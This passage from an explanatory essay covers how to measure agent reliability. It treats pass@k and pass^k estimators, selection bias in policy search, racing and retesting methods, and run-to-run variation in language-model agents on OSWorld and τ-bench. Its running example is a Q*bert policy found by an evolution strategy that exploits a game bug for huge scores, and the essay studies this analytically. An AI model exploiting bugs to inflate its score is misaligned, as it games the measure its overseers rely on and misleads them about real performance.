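An evaluator can estimate both from the same n runs and c successes by going through every possible group of k runs. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, then

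pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

There are 4,060 ways to choose three of the thirty Q\*bert runs. In 1,540 of these groups all three runs failed, and in 56 all three succeeded. So

pass@3 = 1 − 1,540 / 4,060 = 62%

pass^3 = 56 / 4,060 = 1.4%

A player who can restart the game twice and keep the best result will probably see the bug (pass@3), but one who needs it three times in a row will get it in only about one of every 70 sets of three runs (pass^3). Both figures are calculated from the count of 8 in 30, so they add no information to it, and its uncertainty carries over to them. The interval of 14% to 44% for the success rate becomes 37% to 83% for pass@3 and 0.3% to 9% for pass^3 (arithmetic).

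#### Why the estimators count groups

Cubing the measured success rate, which here gives (8/30)³, or 1.9%, overestimates pass^3 on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that cubing amounts to drawing three runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count two or three times. If the true success rate were exactly 8/30, the true pass^3 would be 1.9%. Over many sets of thirty runs, the cubed estimate would average 2.4%, while the estimator based on groups would average 1.9%. Calculating pass@k directly from the measured success rate gives results that are too low on average.

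The group method has a drawback when successes are scarce, because it gives exactly zero for pass^k whenever c is smaller than k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests language-model agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, reports the biased shortcut for that reason. In an extreme case, a policy that succeeds in 19 of 20 runs gets a pass^20 of 0% by the group method and 36% by the shortcut. The cleaner solution is to make many more runs than k.

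#### Which question each one answers

pass@k grew out of program synthesis. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, translated plain-language descriptions into code and measured the share of problems that their system solved within a budget of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the group-based estimator for pass@k. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% when it had 100.

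However, someone has to recognise the successful attempt. For programs, tests can do this. With 100 attempts per problem, another version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when the tests were used to choose a program, but only 44.5% when the choice was the program to which the model assigned the highest probability. pass@k therefore overstates what a user gets if nobody can check the results, or if a failed attempt does damage that a later success can't undo.

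Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can favor a less consistent model. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2, which keeps answers similar, and its best pass@100 at 0.8, which makes them more varied. An evaluator who chose the temperature for pass@100 would therefore make the model's first attempt less likely to succeed.

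*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for customer-service agents, which have to treat every customer correctly. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Raising 61% to the eighth power would have given about 2%. The actual figure is higher because pass^k is calculated for each task and then averaged, and some tasks were much easier than others. An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass^k from the overall success rate alone.

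Milletarì and Kundu give a newer example of single-attempt success and pass@k showing different results. They compared a language model before and after further training on the tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Success on a single attempt rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. But the gap in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant, and in pass@20 the two versions were almost equal. The training seems to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

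#### Repeated attempts that share a condition

Both estimators assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption fails if an agent changes a database and nobody restores it before the next attempt.

The attempts also have to vary in the same way the user's will. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) calculates the chance that all k attempts succeed when they share a hidden condition that affects their success rate, p. That chance is the average of p^k over the possible conditions, which is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k.

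Q\*bert with no-op starts is the extreme case, because each start seems to trigger the bug either every time or never. Suppose the true rate is 8/30 and a player plays three games. If each game has a new random start, the chance that all three trigger the bug is 1.9%, and the chance that at least one does is 61%. If the player draws one start and replays it three times, both chances are 27%.

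## Telling the highest-scoring policy from a reliable one

The figures so far describe a policy that someone had already picked for testing, but how they picked it also matters. A search that tries many policies and keeps the highest-scoring one will often keep a lucky one, whose score overstates how good it is. Statisticians call this selection bias.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose that candidate i has a true average score μ(i), and that a test gives

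S(i) = μ(i) + e(i)

where e(i) is luck, which averages zero for every candidate. If the evaluator picks a candidate in advance and tests it, the score is right on average. But if the evaluator tests several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, w, then

E[S(w) − μ(w)] ≥ 0

The highest-scoring candidate, w, has a measured score at least as high as that of b, the truly best candidate, but its true average is no higher. So w must have had at least as much luck as b. On average, b's luck is zero, because the test results don't affect which candidate is truly best.

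Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this problem for people who choose between options by their estimated value. In a simple example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten equally good options it would average about 1.5, and with 100 about 2.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winner among 798 options, the number of copies in each round of the Freiburg search, would look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is.

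The bias is smaller when the candidates really differ, because a candidate that is far ahead of the others doesn't need luck to win. In a correction to some of their simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart.

The top Atari score can exceed the true average by much more than it would if scores followed a bell curve. Suppose, using the round values from the last section, that a run scores 975,000 points if it triggers the Q\*bert bug and 4,400 if it doesn't, and that every copy has a 1% chance of triggering it. The true average is then about 14,000 points. At least one of the 798 copies will almost certainly trigger the bug, so the top score will be 975,000, about ten standard deviations above the average.

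One response is to correct the winner's score instead of taking it at face value. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This kind of analysis treats the candidates as members of a group and pulls each estimate toward the group's average. In the simplest case,

corrected score = m + (S − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

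where m is the average over all candidates, τ is the standard deviation of their true averages, and σ is the standard deviation of the luck. If the candidates are all equally good, τ is zero and the test results are worth nothing.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the correction can be drastic. Suppose the copies in one round have true success rates that average 27%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A copy that triggers the bug in its only episode then has an expected success rate of about 30%, and one that misses it has an expected rate of about 25%. The correction gives a more realistic expectation, but when every copy has played the same number of episodes, it doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help the search choose between them.

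### How much one lucky episode counts

If 1% of the 798 copies in a Freiburg round trigger the bug in their one episode, those eight copies take the first eight of the fifty ranks that count. With the rank weights described earlier, their share of the update is

(8 × ln 50.5 − ln 8!) / (50 × ln 50.5 − ln 50!) = 20.8 / 47.6 ≈ 44%

The share depends heavily on how many copies the search keeps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried six values between 10 and 400, found that different games had different best values, and settled on 50 for all of them. For eight lucky copies, the same formula gives:

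| Copies kept | Share of the update from eight lucky copies |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 50 | 44% |
| 400 | 9% |

Ranking reduces the influence of the lucky copies. If the search had weighted the best fifty by their actual scores, the eight lucky copies would have supplied about 98% of the update. OpenAI's strategy spreads weight much more evenly because it weights all the copies by rank, in equal steps from 0 to nearly 1. By simple arithmetic, eight lucky copies out of 798 would then carry only about 2% of the total weight. This may be one reason none of OpenAI's three Q\*bert policies showed the bug, but with three training runs per strategy, the difference could easily be chance.

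A strong response to rare luck can help the search. An exploit that first appears in one copy out of a hundred will probably vanish unless the search moves toward the copies that found it. The strong response becomes a problem once the exploit is common.

### When every place goes to a lucky copy

If 27% of the copies trigger the bug, about 213 do so in each round. Only fifty can go into the average, so all fifty are copies that succeeded. A copy that would succeed from all thirty starts looks the same as one that would succeed from only three and happened to get one of them.

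The fifty places fill up well before that, at a success rate of about 6.3%. Above that rate, the ranking among successful copies depends on how many points they collected. The episode has a time limit and the bug seems to yield points at a fairly steady rate, so copies that reach it sooner will tend to rank higher. The search therefore directly favors a faster exploit, but only indirectly favors a more reliable one.

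The indirect pressure comes from the fact that a more reliable copy is more likely to be among the successful ones. If the copies' true success rates have an average of q and a variance of v, then

average true rate of the successful copies = q + v/q

If the copies' true success rates average 27% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the copies that succeed in a single episode have an average true rate of about 31%, a gain of nearly 4 points. Selecting the fifty copies with the highest true rates would give an average between 45% and 50%. Selecting on a single episode therefore improves reliability only about a fifth as much as selecting on true rates would.

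The pressure also weakens as the policy improves. At an average rate of 80% with the same spread, the gain is just over 1 point. These figures apply only to the copies. The next network is made by averaging the weights of fifty networks, which doesn't average their success rates, so it may do better or worse. We can't tell whether more training would have raised the Freiburg policy's rate above 8 in 30.

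This kind of ranking does little to preserve steady play. If 250 copies in a round behaved like the exploit policy and the other 548 scored 16,675 every time, about 67 of the 250 would trigger the bug, enough to fill all fifty places. None of the 548 steady copies would influence the next network, even though a steady copy would beat an exploiting copy in nearly three games out of four.

### The exploit policy and its steady rival

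The Freiburg search's second five-hour training run on Q\*bert produced a policy much like those steady copies, averaging 16,673 with a spread of 6. The exploit policy's mean is about sixteen times as high, but its median is almost certainly lower, since 22 of its 30 scores seem to have been only a few thousand. If each policy played one game, the steady one would probably score higher about 73% of the time.

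The mean favours the exploit policy because a successful run scores so high. With the round values used above, a policy that triggered the bug in one game out of 79 would match the steady policy's mean. To have the higher median, it would have to trigger the bug in more than half of its games.

More testing doesn't settle which of the two is better. Suppose an evaluator gives each policy the same number of episodes and keeps the one with the higher mean or the higher median. The chance of keeping the exploit policy, if its true rate is 8/30, is then (arithmetic):

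| Episodes per policy | Chosen by mean | Chosen by median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 18% |
| 11 | 97% | 5% |

Extra episodes make the choice of policy more predictable, but average score and reliability lead to opposite choices. More accurate averages are therefore not enough to identify a reliable policy. An evaluator who wants one has to build reliability into the selection rule, for example by ranking policies on their success rate or their worst runs.

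### Giving every candidate more episodes

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to run each copy several times and average its scores. By the square-root rule, ten episodes per copy would cut the winner's expected overstatement from 3.2 standard deviations of a single score to about 1.0. In the earlier example, the fifty chosen copies would have an average true success rate of a little under 40% instead of 30%, but the search would need 7,980 episodes per round instead of 798.

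With the original budget, the search could test only about 80 copies ten times each. The winner's overstatement would fall further, to about 0.8, because there would be fewer candidates to choose from. The search would also explore only a tenth as many variations, so it could miss the exploit entirely.

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) studies algorithms that search for a collection of good solutions with different behaviours. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into the cells of a grid by how they behave, such as how a robot walks, and replaces the one in each cell only when a new solution scores higher. A solution that gets one lucky score may therefore stay in its cell for the rest of the search.

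The tests used a simulated arm, six-legged robot, two-legged walker and four-legged "ant", with up to 16,384 episodes per round. Every algorithm had the same number of episodes, so one that tested each new solution repeatedly could try fewer of them. The quality of each final solution was measured as the median of another 512 runs.

Plain MAP-Elites did badly. On the walker, after retesting, its collection scored lower than that of an algorithm that generated random solutions and kept the best. Testing every new solution several times was also surprisingly weak. It did worse than plain MAP-Elites with the smallest budget, and no better on the six-legged robot and the ant. Flageat and Cully argue that early solutions are often brittle but useful as starting points for better ones, and that repeated testing removes them too soon.

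They distinguish estimating a solution's average score more accurately from favouring solutions that give the same result each time, and this distinction also applies to Q\*bert. Repeating every test and ranking by the average achieves only the first goal. In the walker and ant tasks, the noise was in the robot's starting position and speed, and some ways of moving cope with that better than others. For example, if the wrong leg starts high, a hopping robot is more likely to fall than one that uses both legs equally.

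### Retesting the leaders

A search can save episodes by running extra ones only for candidates that have already scored well. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) did this with a genetic algorithm that played 13 Atari games. In each round, about 1,000 networks played one episode each. The algorithm picked parents at random from the top scorers and made new networks by adding random numbers to the parents' weights. It also carried the best network over unchanged. To choose that network, it ran each of the top ten for another 30 episodes and took the one with the highest average.

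The retest adds 300 episodes to a round of about 1,000, an increase of 30%. It improves only the selection of the one network that survives unchanged, because each parent is still chosen on its score in a single episode.

When retesting the top-scoring policies, the evaluator should leave out their first scores, because luck has inflated them. Suppose a Q\*bert policy triggers the bug once and then fails to trigger it in all thirty retests. Its average over the retests is 4,400, but including the first score raises that to about 36,000, which still beats the steady policy's 16,673.

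The best retest score is also biased upward, because the evaluator has again picked a maximum. Suppose ten copies have each triggered the bug once, and their true success rates average 30% with a spread of about 10 points. If each plays another thirty games, the top scorer's measured rate will average about 50%, but its true rate will average only a little over 40% (both figures calculated here).

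Such and colleagues avoided this with a separate final test. For each training run, they took the highest-scoring of the networks that had survived unchanged and averaged its scores over 200 new episodes. A high score from a large search is a reason to test again, but some winners do score well again. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, Such and colleagues ran a very large search of random, untrained networks and kept the best, which scored 3,620. Its median on 200 other starts was 3,170, about 12% lower but still far above the average of 797 that they quote for the DQN algorithm.

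Flageat and Cully tried retesting solutions throughout the search. Their Archive-sampling algorithm retests every solution in the grid once per round, updates each solution's average, and sorts the collection again. It also keeps several runners-up in each cell, so that a solution that scores poorly by chance can be tested again. A second version, Parallel-Adaptive-sampling, tests each new solution about as many times as its competitors have been tested.

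On the ant, the hardest of the four tasks, these two algorithms did better than all the others. On both the walker and the ant, their solutions were also significantly more repeatable than those of plain MAP-Elites. A search can apparently keep brittle solutions as starting points and still end with repeatable ones, provided that it keeps testing them. These algorithms need many evaluations because each round retests the whole grid, which had about a thousand cells.

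Deep-Grid, an algorithm that does not deliberately retest solutions, did best on the other three tasks. It keeps many solutions in each cell and lets any newcomer replace any of them, even one with a high score. Solutions whose variants repeatedly land in the same cell gradually take it over, and lucky ones are soon replaced. Deep-Grid did poorly on the ant task, which had the most weights to search.

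### Racing

A race gives each candidate only as many episodes as it needs. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, built one into an evolution strategy that keeps the best μ of λ policies (here μ is a number of policies, not an average score). It works like this:

1. Run every policy once.
2. Run every undecided policy again, and compute a confidence interval for its average score.
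3. Select a policy if the bottom of its interval is above the top of the intervals of at least λ − μ others.
4. Discard a policy if the top of its interval is below the bottom of at least μ others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until μ policies have won a place or the episodes run out.

If the episodes run out before the race finishes, the strategy fills the remaining places by average score and allows more episodes in the next round; otherwise, it allows fewer. Clearly bad policies drop out after a few runs, which leaves more episodes for the close cases. The researchers prove that the selected policies belong to the best μ with at least the chosen probability, and they report faster and more robust learning. In *Non-linearly increasing resampling in racing algorithms*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel later argue for a more flexible schedule than one new run per policy in each round.

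The 2009 method was tested on small problems, Mountain Car and a simulated swimmer, where the policies had at most 30 weights, compared with 1.7 million in the Freiburg network. The default number of candidates for 30 weights is 14, far fewer than the 798 used for the Freiburg network.

Q\*bert would cause further difficulties. The simpler of the two intervals extends on either side of the average by

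R × √(ln(2/δ) / (2t))

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, t is the number of episodes, and δ is the permitted chance of error. If scores can range from zero to a million and δ is 5%, the interval after thirty episodes is still ±248,000. Separating the exploit policy from its steady rival would take about 120 episodes each, even before the extra allowance that a race needs for checking the results repeatedly (arithmetic).

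The second type of interval uses the observed spread of the scores and is narrower for policies whose scores vary little. But both types require researchers to know the range of possible scores in advance. A range based on the other two five-hour Freiburg policies for Q\*bert, which averaged less than 17,000, would have been too narrow by a factor of more than fifty, and the guarantee would have failed for the runs that used the bug.

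The guarantee also applies to average scores, so a successful race would pick the exploit policy over the steady one. To select for reliability, the researchers could race the policies on whether each run meets a stated standard, such as scoring at least 10,000. Each run would then count as 0 or 1, so the range is known and a few enormous scores can't outweigh many failures.

### A final test that plays no part in the selection

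Whatever the selection method, a policy's reported performance should come from runs that did not influence the choice. These runs take little computation compared with the search. A final test of 200 episodes, as in *Deep Neuroevolution*, has only a quarter as many episodes as one round of the Freiburg search.

The thirty Freiburg test runs largely meet this standard. The researchers tested the average network from the last round rather than the copy with the luckiest score, and they published results for all three training runs. There was still some selection, because the policy attracted attention for showing the bug in its tests. But at a true rate near 27%, almost every set of thirty runs would have shown the bug. Selection bias therefore doesn't account for the 8 in 30, though it helps explain how a search could produce such an unreliable policy and score it as a success.

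New episodes can repeat the conditions used in training. If the game had only thirty possible starts, as the standard software suggests, the search had already used all of them many times, so the final test measures how the policy performs on its training starts. To find out whether the exploit works under other conditions, an evaluator has to add starts or disturbances that the search never used.

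### Robustness to changes in the weights

There is a reason to expect evolution strategies to produce robust policies without any retesting. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that OpenAI's type of strategy doesn't look for a single good network. It looks for a position θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

where f is the score, ε is a set of random numbers, and σ is the size of the changes to the weights. J is the average score of a whole cloud of networks around θ, so a network that scores well only with very exact weights isn't attractive unless its neighbours score well too.

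Lehman and colleagues first demonstrate this on artificial problems with two weights. In one, the score rises toward a peak but drops to zero in a hole at the very top. With a large σ, the search settles in the middle of the hole, because most of the cloud lies on the high ground around it. In another, the score rises along a path that gets narrower. The search stops partway, where enough of the cloud still fits on the path.

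The researchers then compared policies that made a simulated humanoid walk, each a network with about 167,000 weights. The policies came from an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a standard method that adjusts the weights by following a gradient. All of them scored around 6,000. The researchers measured each policy's average score over 1,000 episodes, made 1,000 randomly altered versions of it, and ran each version 100 times. They defined a policy's robustness as the median score of its altered versions divided by its own score.

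Across ten policies per method, the evolution strategy produced significantly more robust policies than the other methods. The genetic algorithm's policies were the least robust, even when the alterations were reduced to the much smaller size used in their training.

The strength of this effect depends on σ. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, with a large enough population, an evolution strategy follows the same direction as a finite-difference method, which estimates the slope by comparing altered networks with the current one. This doesn't contradict Lehman and colleagues, because the proof uses alterations of the same size for both methods, while they compared large alterations with tiny ones.

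*Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) shows that if the score changes smoothly with the weights, the slope of J differs from the ordinary slope by an amount that grows with σ². A smaller σ therefore brings the search closer to ordinary gradient-following, which lacks the built-in preference for robust neighbourhoods. It also makes the estimate noisier, so the search needs larger populations. This result is only a rough guide for Q\*bert, where scores don't change smoothly because a tiny change to the weights can decide whether the agent hits the bug.

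Lehman and colleagues leave open whether policies that tolerate changed weights also tolerate noise in the task. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reply that, in some games, even their best policies were not robust to noise in the environment. The Q\*bert policy is a clear example, but it doesn't directly test whether the two kinds of tolerance go together, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report how well it tolerated changed weights.

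A policy can be robust to small changes in its weights but not to different starts. A small weight change may leave nearly all of the agent's moves the same, while a different start puts Coily somewhere else when the round ends. So a policy could keep its eight successful starts under almost any small change to its weights and still fail from the other twenty-two.

The Freiburg strategy also differs from the one Lehman and colleagues studied in that it discards all but the best 50 copies. The scores of the other 748 don't affect the update as long as they stay below the cut, so a direction that makes a few copies excellent and ruins the rest can look as good as one that improves them all. The pressure toward robust weights is therefore probably weaker than in a method that averages over all the copies.

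### Turning a brittle solution into a reliable policy

A low success rate can be improved. Go-Explore, the family of algorithms in *First return, then explore*, separates finding a solution from making it reliable. In its first stage, it saves game states in an archive, grouping screens that look alike. It repeatedly picks a saved state, restores the game to that point, takes random actions, and adds any new states it reaches to the archive. For each group, it keeps the highest-scoring sequence of actions that reached it.

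This stage produces a list of joystick moves, not a policy that reacts to the screen. The list works in the exact game that produced it, but one late input can make the remaining moves fail. In the second stage, the researchers train a neural network using the best sequences as demonstrations. The agent practises from near the end of a demonstration, then from earlier and earlier points, until it can play the whole game. The researchers use sticky actions throughout this stage, so the agent has to learn to recover from small errors.

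The researchers applied both stages to eleven difficult games. The table gives the scores from the first stage and the trained policies' mean scores with sticky actions for six of them, along with the average human score:

| Game | Best sequences | Trained policy | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | 12,017 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
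| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |

The trained policy scored higher than the first stage in seven of the eleven games, the same in Freeway and lower in three, including Gravitar, where it scored 43% lower. It beat the human average in all eleven. The researchers give two reasons why training could improve on the demonstrations. Training is better at fine adjustments that gain a few more points, and it can draw on ten demonstrations from separate searches, following the best one while still learning from the rest.

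With extra information about each game, such as which room the agent is in, the trained policies averaged 1,731,645 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, above the human record of 1.2 million. As with Q\*bert, a high mean score doesn't prove that a policy is reliable.

The same paper reports an actual success rate for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified shelf out of four, two of which had latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, never received the reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for every shelf, and after the second stage the arm succeeded in 99% of trials.

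Nobody seems to have tried this on the Q\*bert exploit, but the eight successful runs could serve as demonstrations. A researcher could train a new policy from them with varied starts and sticky actions, then measure its success rate on fresh runs. Training from demonstrations takes a lot of computing, which is why the Go-Explore researchers skipped that stage for the 44 Atari games that other algorithms already played well.

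How far the success rate could rise depends on how exact the timing has to be. If the bug needed one input on an exact frame, a stickiness of 0.25 would limit it to 75% per attempt, and with four such inputs the limit would be about 32% (0.75^4). If the agent has a wider window, as players' reports of reproducing the glitch by hand suggest, it could learn to wait for the right moment and succeed much more often.

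A policy could also trigger the bug in more games by making more attempts. The Freiburg policy's low scores suggest that in its failed games it didn't get far beyond the first pyramid. If the bug can appear at the end of any round, a better player would get several chances per game. At 27% per round, a policy that always finished five pyramids would trigger the bug in about 79% of games, without better timing.

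The success rate of 8 in 30 describes one policy under one set of starts, and the exploit could work more often under others. A game developer should not dismiss the bug because it worked in only 27% of runs. The search needed to find it only once, and a second round of training could aim directly at making it reliable.

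## Repeating runs of agents built on language models

If the start alone decides whether the Freiburg policy triggers the Q\*bert bug, replaying one start always gives the same outcome. But an agent built on a language model can succeed in one run and fail in the next from the same start. Such an agent consists of the model and a harness, the program that shows the model a screen or a file, carries out the actions the model chooses, and returns the results.

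In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5-based agent on OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop computer tasks. Over ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. So on roughly two tasks in five, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

### What can vary from an identical start

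A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random using these probabilities. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw can lead to a different plan and different actions.

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, but runs can still differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons runs differ at temperature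 0. As in a game-playing network, rounding can change the choice only when the top options are nearly tied, but this happens many times in a long text.

The variation between runs can be small. *MemCode* (2026), which presents a long-term memory for agents, reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature 0. The best and worst runs differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points.

The agent's environment can change too, since a website may load more slowly or a tool may fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, add that a provider can change the software behind a model's name at any time, so a team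 that rents a model can't hold it constant.

An agent given an ambiguous request, such as "tidy up this spreadsheet", may interpret it differently from run to run. If the grader accepts only one interpretation, some runs will fail even though the agent's approach was reasonable. Ambiguity alone doesn't cause this variation, because an agent that always interpreted the request the same way would always do the same thing.

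If the grader is also a language model, an evaluator can measure how much its scores vary by grading the same recorded runs several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, graded recorded runs from two models three times each, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Rerunning the agents from scratch gave 1.21 and 0.70. The grader may therefore account for much of the variation, but three repetitions are too few to say how much, and one of the models had different settings in the two tests.

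Recording how each run ended also helps, because fixing runs that never reach a verdict takes different work from improving the agent's judgement. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the touchscreen systems in cars. The agent ran six scenarios five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs gave the most common result for their scenario. Most of the variation came from runs that hit a step limit or used up their retries before reaching a verdict, though one scenario seems to have produced conflicting verdicts as well.

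### Testing the sources one at a time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one suspected source of unreliability at a time and compared the share of OSWorld tasks that an agent solved in all three runs (pass^3) with the share it solved in a single run.

In the first test, three smaller open models ran at a sampling temperature of 0 with batch-invariant inference, which keeps the arithmetic the same whatever else the server is processing. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

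Even with deterministic decoding, Qwen solved 29.3% of tasks in a single run but only 16.6% in all three. The agents would have repeated every run exactly if nothing else had varied, so something besides the choice of tokens must have differed between runs, most likely the timing or appearance of the desktop. The researchers also had each agent write a plan once and follow it in every run. This added little to the effect of deterministic decoding for OpenCUA and UI-TARS, and only returned Qwen to about its original result.

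The other tests used three stronger models. In one, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop that left the task the same. In another, they rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success. Finally, they kept the rewritten instructions and gave each agent a plan based on what had worked and failed in its earlier runs, then revised that plan after another round. The table shows the share of tasks solved in a single run, followed by the share solved in all three:

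| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes | 56.1%, 41.6% | 67.5%, 55.7% | 51.6%, 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and revised plan | 72.5%, 65.1% | 73.0%, 66.2% | 56.3%, 42.4% |

Cosmetic changes significantly reduced Claude's reliability. Clearer instructions helped all three models, and learning from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect that Claude tends to solve tasks by writing code, whose effects their feedback tool often missed.

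An agent that gets better at a task will also solve it three times in a row more often, so a higher pass^3 doesn't by itself mean that the agent has become more consistent. Dividing pass^3 by the success rate for single runs gives the chance that two more runs succeed when one has succeeded. With clearer instructions, this chance rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. Kimi succeeded more often with the clearer instructions, but its chance of repeating a success twice stayed at about 70% (all calculated from the table).

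Another reason for caution about the rewritten instructions is that the researchers based them on the scripts that grade the tasks. They tried not to make the tasks trivial, but a real user may never think to state some of the requirements.

In another experiment, a simulated user clarified the task during a run by telling the agent what was wrong after a failure. The agent could retry up to five times. Its pass^3 rose to 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. Some of that gain came from the extra attempts. With the same number of retries but no explanation, pass^3 was 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%, so the explanations helped Kimi most.

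### A score for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency, which is how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p(t) is the share of runs that succeed on task t, and there are T tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p(t) − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If a customer-service agent approves the same refund request in three runs out of five, the task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. If it approves the request in four runs out of five, the task scores 0.36.

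Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, published enough detail to work through a full example. They ran a coding agent with the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenarios:

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Score for each scenario | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

The scores add up to 18.88, and dividing by 32 gives an outcome consistency of 0.59. The agent passed 72.5% of its runs overall. If it had passed each scenario at that rate, its consistency would have been 0.20.

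The formula gives full marks to an agent that fails every time, so it needs a success rate beside it. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can rebuild electronic circuits from experiments on their pins. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max made two attempts each, and each model's two scores were similar only because both were close to zero.

The other drawback is that using only a few runs makes an agent look steadier than it is. A task that the agent passes exactly half the time should score 0, but the formula gives an average score of 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three. This happens because an odd number of runs can't split evenly between passes and failures, and the split is often lopsided by chance. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare scores from different numbers of runs.

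### Reliability and accuracy over two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied this measure and eleven others to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

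Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. The agents usually took similar kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order.

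The overall reliability score covers much more than repeated success. It averages three parts:

- consistency of outcomes, of actions, and of costs such as time and computing
- robustness to tool failures, changed data formats and rephrased requests
- predictability, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results

Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total, and an agent that always gets the right answer but takes a different route each time would lose points. That suits a company that has to audit every step, but a user who cares only about results should look at outcome consistency separately. The parts also improved unevenly. Newer models' stated confidence matches their success rates noticeably better, but many models still do worse when someone rephrases the request.

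The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used only two benchmarks, with a single harness for each, and other harnesses might give different results. They ran the agents at temperature 0, which removes a source of variation that many real agents have, so the scores may be too high. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation, so readers should use the figures in the published version.

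### The objection that capability is enough

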